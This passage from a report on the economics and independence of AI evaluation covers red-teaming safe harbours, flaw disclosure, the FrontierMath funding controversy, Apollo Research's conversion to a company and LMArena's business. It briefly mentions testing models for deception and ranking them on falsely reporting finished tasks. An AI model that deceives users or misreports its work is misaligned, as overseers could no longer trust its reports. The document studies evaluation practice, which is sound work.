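Companies that adopt the promise can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic had narrower arrangements for outside researchers. OpenAI chose the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom might work only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asked security testers to do only what was necessary to prove a fault, and not to tell anyone else about it without notice from the company. None of these accounts, the latest from early 2026, describes a major developer that had made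 both promises in full.

### Reporting a fault to everyone it affects

A tester with legal protection still has to work out whom to tell about a flaw, because the same jailbreak may work on models from several companies and a fault in one model may affect every product built on it. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, a scheme that adapts the procedure for reporting software vulnerabilities. It adds a way to settle disputes, since people often disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a fault.

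Shayne Longpre, who led the safe harbour paper, and several colleagues proposed shared fault reporting in 2025 and then built a working system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing systems run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault.

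FLARE-AI is a single form meant to connect such systems rather than replace them. Its first questions are whether the fault has already caused harm, whether somebody could deliberately exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because even sending evidence of such material may be illegal, those reports go no further, and the form directs the person to the proper authorities. Everyone else fills in at least six fields and can add up to about 30. They can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

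The form's designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting faults they had already found. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Its clearest benefit for volunteers is that they no longer have to write the same unpaid report several times, but it gives them no legal protection.

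### What each level of access can show

Even with permission to test a model, an evaluator may be able to examine only part of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Proof that a model can do something, but only weak evidence that it can't |
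| Grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible answers and some internal signals, or retrain the model on chosen data | Better estimates of how often a behaviour occurs and how dangerous the model could become |
| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal workings | The best available evidence about abilities and behaviour that ordinary questions fail to bring out |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). She would need about 3,000 attempts, all of which cost money, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With grey-box access that shows the probability the model assigns to each word, she could calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This can save an evaluator with few credits a great deal of computing.

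A model may also refuse a request that it could otherwise answer because of its safety training. Retraining can remove the refusal and reveal what the model could do for someone who bypassed that training. White-box methods have uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning did not reveal, but they can't prove that a model has no others.

Short testing periods also limit what testers can conclude. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

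Developers have reasons to restrict evaluators' access. The probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal trade secrets such as its size, and a leaked description of its safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators use selected tools through an interface.

Volunteers with the right hardware already have white-box access to models that anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta's downloadable Llama models were popular with red teamers, partly because the company couldn't stop their work by closing an account. But a result from Llama may not hold for ChatGPT, and most of the public uses models that outsiders can test only by sending prompts.

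### Who designs a test and who controls its resources

Adan and colleagues separate two kinds of control. Whoever has design authority decides what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Whoever has infrastructure authority controls the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The two can be in different hands, which gives four combinations:

| | Evaluator controls the resources | Others control the resources |
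|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence: it can do the work, within its budget | Dependent innovation: it needs someone else's help to run or repeat the test |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design: it runs other people's tests | Extractive collaboration: it supplies data or labour |

The researchers applied this framework to African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They searched academic databases, reports and public code, and found more than 200 candidate sources. They examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects that tested something identifiable, concerned Africa and had enough documentation. Three researchers classified each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they agreed.

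Only two of the projects that could be rated reached high independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu using about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets for testing whether models recognise sentiment. They had no dedicated funding, so they used their own computers and some paid cloud services, and volunteers labelled the tweets. Neither project needed much computing, which suggests that a small group can work independently if it chooses a test that fits its budget.

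Four projects designed their own tests but were only partly independent. Three came from Masakhane, the African language collective, and relied on credits or short-term grants. The fourth, by the South African company Lelapa AI, ran on eight high-end processors that Microsoft provided through free credits. Lelapa's rating depends heavily on one of the study's rules. Under that rule, a charity's grant counts as fully under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but company credits count as only partly so. The rule is reasonable because a company can withdraw its credits early. But Sunbird's grant will also run out, so Lelapa and Sunbird may differ less in practice than their ratings suggest.

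A lack of hardware was not always the obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card to train a model that analyses fetal ultrasound images, and tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, while researchers in Spain designed and analysed the study, a division of work that more computing credits would not have changed.

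Adan and colleagues then examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot. The second, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, tested AI agents. The researchers recorded each of the ten members' roles in each exercise, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no record of running models in any of the three. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone doesn't explain which members ran models.

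### Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise

Kenya's AI Safety Institute did a large share of the intellectual work. Its researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with tools for the agents to use. They translated test data into Kiswahili, annotated the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Singapore, which led the fraud part of the exercise, ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis.

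Suppose a developer releases a new model a month later, and the Kenyan institute wants to know whether the model will write convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili. The institute's staff know the tasks and can judge the answers. But the published record doesn't show that they have the computing power to run the model, or the right to reuse the tools they helped build. They might have to wait for the next joint exercise.

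The arrangement may also have affected quality. The exercise used AI models to score the agents' behaviour, and their scores disagreed with human reviewers' judgements in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model. In most risk categories, disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring. Sharing control might not have fixed the problem, though, because AI models often handle these languages less well.

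None of this shows that anyone excluded Kenya. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors of the report, and their role had grown since the previous exercise, when they annotated and analysed answers but wrote no tasks. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenyan staff may have run models without this being reported, or may have preferred to leave that work to Singapore, and they plan interviews to find out how the institutes divided the work. The pilot's report gives even less detail, naming only the three institutes that led it. Kenya's part in the two later exercises also accounts for two of the 12 African projects, so the joint exercises are not a fully separate check on the African findings.

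### Credits that a provider can withdraw

Critics of computing credits argue that an evaluator can't be independent of a company that can stop its work. Masakhane's benchmark Uhura, which tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked there. This kind of dependence can lead to structural capture.

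Defenders of credits can reply that many of these tests would not exist without them. AfroBench, another Masakhane project, used credits from Google and OpenAI to compare models across 64 African languages, more than any earlier benchmark. The project published the results and a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. Adan and colleagues describe no case in which a provider cut off credits because of an unwelcome finding. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small, and the study would not have found tests that evaluators quietly decided not to run.

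The defence of accepting credits from developers is strongest for a single study, because the developer can't take back results that are already public. It is weaker for monitoring, which requires repeating the test on each new model. An evaluator that has to reapply every year has the most to lose when its earlier results have become useful for comparison. Refusing all credits would avoid this problem but prevent many good studies. Developers could instead offer credits for several years, put the right to publish in writing and let an outside body choose the recipients.

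Until they do, evaluators can reduce the risk by drawing on several sources of support. IrokoBench, a Masakhane-led benchmark in 17 African languages, had five, so no single company could easily have ended the project. But each source required a separate application, and in a volunteer project someone has to write them unpaid.

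## Evaluators that earn money from developers or investors

An evaluator with paying customers spends less time applying for grants and free credits. From 2024, more evaluators began selling their work. Among the buyers, the companies that build the models had the most money and the greatest need for hard tests. Epoch AI stayed a nonprofit but took paid commissions from developers. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people, became a company. LMArena, now called Arena, used votes from unpaid participants to grow from a university project into a business valued at $3.1 billion.

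### Why evaluators began to sell tests

Apollo's early years show how uncertain grants can be. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,535,480 for Apollo's start-up costs. A second grant of $2,178,700 followed. Yet in December 2024 Apollo was still asking for donations while advertising several jobs, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024).

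Meanwhile, two kinds of customer had appeared: developers who wanted to know how to improve their models, and other businesses that wanted to know which model to buy. Anjney Midha (2025) of the venture capital firm a16z, which invested in LMArena, wrote in *Investing in LMArena* that "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators".

Contracts can also pay for work that nobody would buy. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. It spends any profit, including profit from private studies for developers, on its mission, mainly on research that anyone can read.

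### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. Nat Friedman, who has also given money to EleutherAI, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could read the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

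More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use online editors, in case the text leaked. Epoch told only some of them that an AI company was paying, and never named the company. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the complaint that The Decoder reported.

Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name the company before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not receive permission in time. The first four versions of the paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support. On 20 December OpenAI presented its model o3, which had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, compared with 2 percent for the best earlier model. That day a fifth version of the paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch still did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

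In January 2025 an Epoch contractor objected in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and blamed the contract for the delay in disclosing the funding. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part of our agreement". But Epoch later acknowledged that the agreement had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

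Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also began setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu's first comments implied that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said it was still in development. Epoch therefore could not yet use it to check OpenAI's December score.

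Some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, but Epoch's silence denied them that choice. Readers also had good reason to assume that "unpublished" meant no developer had seen the answers.

There is much less evidence that the arrangement distorted scores. OpenAI had promised, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Glazer personally believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it. The public version of o3 scored only about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show misuse, because the public version differed from the one in the demonstration and OpenAI may have used more computing power.

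Access to the questions and answers could have helped OpenAI even if it kept its promise not to train on them. A company with that access can run the test on dozens of experimental models and continue with the ones that do best. Its competitors would have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. Several commenters on the LessWrong post considered this a bigger advantage than the chance to train on 300 problems.

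The effect of ordinary mistakes on scores was better documented. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark, having found faults in 42 percent of its 350 problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12 others, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The corrections raised models' scores but left their order broadly similar, according to Backlist's summary of Epoch's findings, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch's 2026 contracts include a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, so OpenAI may have helped pay for the corrections.

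Epoch's client list also includes these jobs for developers:

- **OpenAI:** a system for checking answers to FrontierMath's unsolved problems (2026).
- **Google DeepMind:** a joint report (2024–25), model evaluations (2025) and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026).
- **xAI:** model evaluations (2025).
- **Anthropic:** a small pilot for a new benchmark (2024).

Investors such as Bridgewater and Sequoia have also hired Epoch. The list gives no prices, and Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers can therefore see which developers have paid Epoch, but not how much income it would lose if one of them stopped.

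### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project that has no legal status of its own. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

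Apollo has a new product arm that builds tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. To pay for it, the company raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y, but did not say how much. It still expects philanthropists to support its governance work and some of its research.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can make a profit but has to spend it on its purpose, so it can't offer investors a return or staff a share of the business. A PBC can do both. A charity also can't simply give its assets to investors, so Apollo had to buy its own past work. It hired a firm to value the intellectual property it wanted and paid the nonprofit that amount. The nonprofit's remaining money will go towards its original mission.

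When OpenAI was planning to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) too, it described a PBC's legal duty in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* as balancing the interests of shareholders, other affected people and the public. Apollo's announcement doesn't specify which state's law applies to the company, but Delaware is the usual choice. Delaware law largely lets directors decide how to balance these interests. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. The company has to report on its public purpose every two years, but only to shareholders. A member of the public could not sue a PBC for neglecting its mission if it stopped publishing unflattering test results because they were driving away customers.

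Apollo added its own safeguard by reserving the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. The other directors could outvote him on a board of three, and could outvote two mission directors on a board of six. The announcement mentions no veto. A mission director can still see what the board sees, argue with the other directors and resign in public, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust.

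The new product could influence Apollo's testing in two directions. Reporting that coding agents deceive their users might help Apollo sell monitoring tools, but reporting that one customer's agent is especially deceptive might lose Apollo that customer. Apollo has separate teams for research and product work, but both are part of the same company. Apollo also needs developers' cooperation for its research, including a pilot in which its evaluators worked inside OpenAI.

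### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins, leaving ties aside, is:

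1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of its contests. With an 11-point lead, it should win about 52 percent, an advantage few users would notice.

Two of the project's researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, turned it into a company in April 2025 with Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor. The company raised $100 million in May. In September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses users' votes for developers and other businesses. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its May valuation, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The university's investment arm was one of the two lead investors in that round. The company shortened its name to Arena soon afterwards.

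By June 2026 Arena was earning at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI, so both firms have stakes in companies that Arena ranks.

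The voters get free use of the models but no money. In January 2026 LMArena counted 50 million votes since its first investment round. At one minute each, those votes would have taken about 833,000 hours, worth $12.5 million at $15 an hour. This estimate is rough, partly because The Next Web gave a much lower count of "more than 10 million" evaluations in June. Many voters would also have used a chatbot anyway, and clicking on the better answer takes little effort.

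Still, Arena sells the votes. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that developers pay according to how many votes and prompts they use. While collecting the 50 million votes, Arena released 145,000 contests as open data, equal to about 0.3 percent of that total. It also funds outside academic research on evaluation. But voters have no say in who buys their judgements, and unlike Masakhane's volunteers, they don't become authors.

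### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed criticism of the ranking appeared in April 2025, the month the company was formed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined datasets covering about two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said the study began when Cohere noticed that users saw its model less often than competitors' models.

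Their main complaint was that developers could privately test several unnamed versions of a model, compare the results and release only the best. Between January and March 2025 the researchers identified 27 such versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and chance moves each score by about 10 points in either direction, roughly the uncertainty in the Cohere team's own tests. The highest score would on average be about 20 points above the model's true rating, whereas the score of a single copy would on average equal it.

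Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but their paper reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

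A second complaint concerned unequal access to data. A developer that connects its model to the site receives the prompts users send to it, so developers whose models appear more often collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. They then found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model's results on other kinds of task improved little.

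LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test private versions, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It pointed out that the size of the simulated effect depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new users voted. The two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was consistent with chance. LMArena added that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the training result may not carry over to human voters.

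LMArena's objections to the numbers are mostly sound, but they deal with luck. A developer that tests many versions can also find the one whose style voters like best, and that advantage will persist as new votes come in. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true if the winning version is better in general, but not if it merely pleases people on one website, and the published vote totals don't show which is the case. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the company avoided this point in its first reply. He argued that if developers can quietly discard low scores, the site rewards them for gaming it.

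LMArena objected that open models had 40.9 percent of the contests, not the 8.8 percent Singh and colleagues reported. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' separate estimate for models with downloadable weights gives 38.5 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena agreed to mark retired models more clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. By the researchers' count, Meta had tested 27 versions and Google 10, so the rule would have covered Meta but not Google. LMArena did not accept the researchers' proposals to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a small number of versions, such as three.

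LMArena launched its paid service five months later, so none of this shows that customers bought better treatment. Singh and colleagues suspected that the organisers had made a series of concessions to large developers while struggling to keep up with the work. LMArena already needed those companies' models to attract visitors when it was a free academic project.

### Who can stop the money

The three organisations now depend on outsiders in different ways.

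| | Epoch AI | Apollo Research | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can stop the money** | Mainly donors, and developers for individual contracts | Customers, investors and donors | Customers, who pay for what they use, and investors |
| **Who owns the data** | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath | The company owns the research it bought from the nonprofit | Arena keeps the votes, and developers receive prompts sent to their models |
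| **What it must disclose** | As a US charity, an annual tax return; its client list is voluntary | Under Delaware law, a report to shareholders every two years | As a private company, no public accounts |

Revenue has freed only Arena from relying on donors. Epoch still gets most of its money from gifts and grants, and Apollo still wants philanthropic support. Both now have customers to please as well as donors, though sales may help them survive a sudden loss of grants.

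FrontierMath is the clearest case of a customer restricting an evaluator. Epoch's contract with OpenAI gave OpenAI control over when Epoch could name its sponsor, but it also protected Epoch's right to test OpenAI's models and publish the results. A paid evaluator can negotiate for the freedom to publish, but it has to do so in advance.

Arena has a stronger bargaining position in one respect, because developers quote its rankings when they release models. A company that stopped buying its analysis would still want a high ranking. Any sign of favouritism would also damage the reputation that Arena's business depends on. Credit-rating agencies had reputations to protect before 2008 too, but that did not prevent the conflicts of interest that critics blamed them for.

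Arena's customers pay for what they use, which gives them more power because a developer can cut its spending without cancelling a long contract. Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply people to help train models. Developers therefore pay Arena from the money they spend on improving their products, and those products then appear in its public ranking. This creates a conflict of interest even if the rankings are fair.

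Investors also create pressure to grow. Arena's October valuation was about 31 times the annual rate of revenue it had reported in June, which makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly. Yupp, a rival that also asked the public to compare models, closed in March 2026 despite having raised $33 million.

Arena began ranking models on safety in October 2026, when it introduced an alignment ranking based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. Arena described itself as a neutral third party, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

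The users of Arena's paid service include the world's leading model developers, according to Felicis, one of Arena's main investors, so Arena is ranking the kind of companies that pay it. Its ranking may still be entirely accurate, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they sell services to the companies they evaluate. If Arena published how much each developer pays and when it started paying, outsiders could check whether its models' ratings tend to rise afterwards. They would still have to separate favouritism from real improvement, since customers pay for the service to make their models better.

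## Studies of who pays and what gets examined

The cases of Epoch, Apollo and Arena show how money can tie an evaluator to a developer. Researchers have to compare many evaluators to find out whether funding changes what the whole field examines. A few teams have started to do this by tracing who paid for the tests in developers' documents, scoring what those documents leave out, or asking researchers why they avoid certain methods.

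### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. The researchers matched each evaluation to its evaluator and then to that evaluator's funders, using information both had made public. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68 percent were internal. The remaining 166 or so average roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate, as Epoch AI did from OpenAI for FrontierMath.

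Funding for outside evaluators comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. In a hypothetical case where ten evaluators each picked one main funder at random from ten possible funders, at least one funder would support five or more evaluators only about 1.6 percent of the time. Someone who found such a funder in practice could reasonably conclude that something other than chance was at work.

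But donors don't choose whom to fund at random. Larger foundations will support more groups, and donors who fear the same danger will tend to choose the same experts. There are also few experts to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, which often concentrate on particular risks. Donors could easily choose the same evaluators without coordinating. The ICML result is good evidence that evaluators share funders, but it doesn't show whether those funders affect what the evaluators find.

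Undisclosed funding can make funders on such a map look more or less concentrated than they are, and evaluators with the most awkward funding have the most reason to disclose nothing. Epoch's list leaves out small gifts, so its large donors look slightly more dominant than they are. It also has separate lines for Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he largely finances, so a researcher who counted names would record two independent funders and overstate the variety of donors.

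Staufer and colleagues surveyed 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and drew up a checklist of the background that every evaluation report should give. It includes who the auditors are, what resources and access they had, and who reviewed the work. Developers could add the answers to the system cards they already publish.

System cards are also selective, because developers decide what goes into them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used this choice, along with their control over access, to turn mildly frightening results to their advantage. His essay is commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens. If he is right, an outside evaluation is more likely to appear in a card when its findings make the model look powerful.

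Outsiders account for a much larger share of the EvalEval Coalition's public database, which attributes 92 percent of its 134,652 distinct scores to third parties and 8 percent to developers. The figures are compatible because the database and system cards count different things. An outsider who runs fifty models through a benchmark with twenty parts adds a thousand scores, while a study that took three weeks may get a single line in a system card, so neither count measures effort or importance.

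### What developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues studied what evaluations cover rather than who funds them. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored how thoroughly this material covered each of seven kinds of social impact, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

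| Subject | Average score of companies' release reports | Release reports with nothing on it | Outside results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.97 | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.70 | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 0.59 | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 0.30 | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 0.51 | 54% | 164 |
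| Data and content moderation labour | 0.13 | 92% | 0 |

The last column counts each model separately, so a study of ten models appears ten times. Even so, outsiders clearly have their own preferences, since about half of their results concern sensitive content.

On average, developers' reporting scored 0.77 and outsiders' 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers searched for outside work subject by subject and mostly kept peer-reviewed papers, so an outsider who ignored privacy got no privacy score, while a developer who ignored it got a zero. About two-thirds of the possible entries for the release reports are zeros, and the published averages imply that the rest score about 1.7 on average. Developers therefore explain their tests less fully than outsiders do, but much of the gap comes from subjects they don't report on at all.

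Google had the best average score of any developer, 1.30. Its own reports scored 2.0 on bias and 1.33 on unequal performance, while outside work on its models scored 2.8 and 3.0. Outsiders scored only 1.0 on financial costs and had nothing on labour. Only a developer can say authoritatively where its training data came from, how much computing it used, what that cost, or how many people in which countries labelled the data. Even a developer may lack some information, such as its power consumption, which can vary with a data centre's location, because some computing providers won't disclose the postcode.

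Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models, for 45 to 90 minutes each, to find out why the gaps exist. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, which fits the relatively high scores for sensitive content. A third said that companies don't report environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Some developers had reported these costs before, so they evidently knew how to do it.

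The profit motive can't be the whole explanation. Nonprofit developers' release reports averaged 0.56, the same as companies' reports, and academic ones averaged 0.77. These averages are rough because there were only 12 nonprofit and 8 academic models. An interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have less money. Good methods for evaluating privacy and labour are also scarce, so even a willing developer would have trouble.

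Another limit of the scores is that they measure how much a report explains, so a well-documented study can score well even if it uses a poor benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues also examined reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, but left them out of the dataset because they covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. The evaluators with the closest access to frontier models were working on different problems from the academics who tested for bias. Funding and access may both have contributed to this division. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot for stereotypes, but a test for dangerous biological knowledge is most useful before the model is released and needs the developer's cooperation.

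### Why few studies involve people

Most AI evaluations test a model without observing anyone using it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. In every discipline compared, researchers valued this kind of research more than they practised it.

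Participants rated obstacles from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Doubts about the usefulness of the research averaged 1.2. One interviewee had a complete proposal for a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and couldn't find the estimated $300,000 it would cost. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000.

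These are two people's estimates, and the lower one probably leaves out salaries. The lower estimate also would not cover most work on frontier agents, since Kapoor and colleagues' comparison of nine models cost about $40,000. Even at $40,000 a paper, a funder could pay for seven computational studies with the money for one large human study. A funder who judged success by the number of publications would therefore favour computational work, even with no opinion about which dangers matter.

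Time can also push researchers toward benchmarks. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with human subjects and wanted to go back to benchmarks because they can produce a good result in a few months. Ethics approval makes studies with human subjects take even longer. Nonprofits and companies often lack an ethics board, so a policy manager at one nonprofit funded university students to do the work.

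The survey asked researchers how useful different methods would be for four risks, from the erosion of people's skills to human extinction. For a serious present-day risk, sociotechnical researchers, who study technology in its social setting, rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives. The statistical model's estimates add up to a preference of about 0.42 points among technical researchers for the same kind of risk, but only about 0.09, which is close to none, for a serious future risk such as human extinction. A donor who worries mainly about future catastrophes and takes advice from technical researchers would therefore hear little demand for studies involving people.

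Supervisors can pass these preferences on. Several junior researchers said that their advisers or institutions discouraged research with human subjects or didn't value it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they considered important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues add that funders signal which methods they want through the wording of their calls, and give OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as examples of calls aimed mainly at technical work. However, one interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders becoming more open to social research.

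Most participants came through one conference, and people who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic to human studies. The survey is better evidence of what discourages interested researchers than of how the whole field divides its effort.

### What funders ask for

Funders' public calls show what work they want done. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, requested proposals on capability evaluations because it thought such tests were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them. It had in mind "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take a particular step, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. These commitments are of little use unless someone can tell when a model has reached that level. A proposal for a good test of dangerous abilities would have suited this call.

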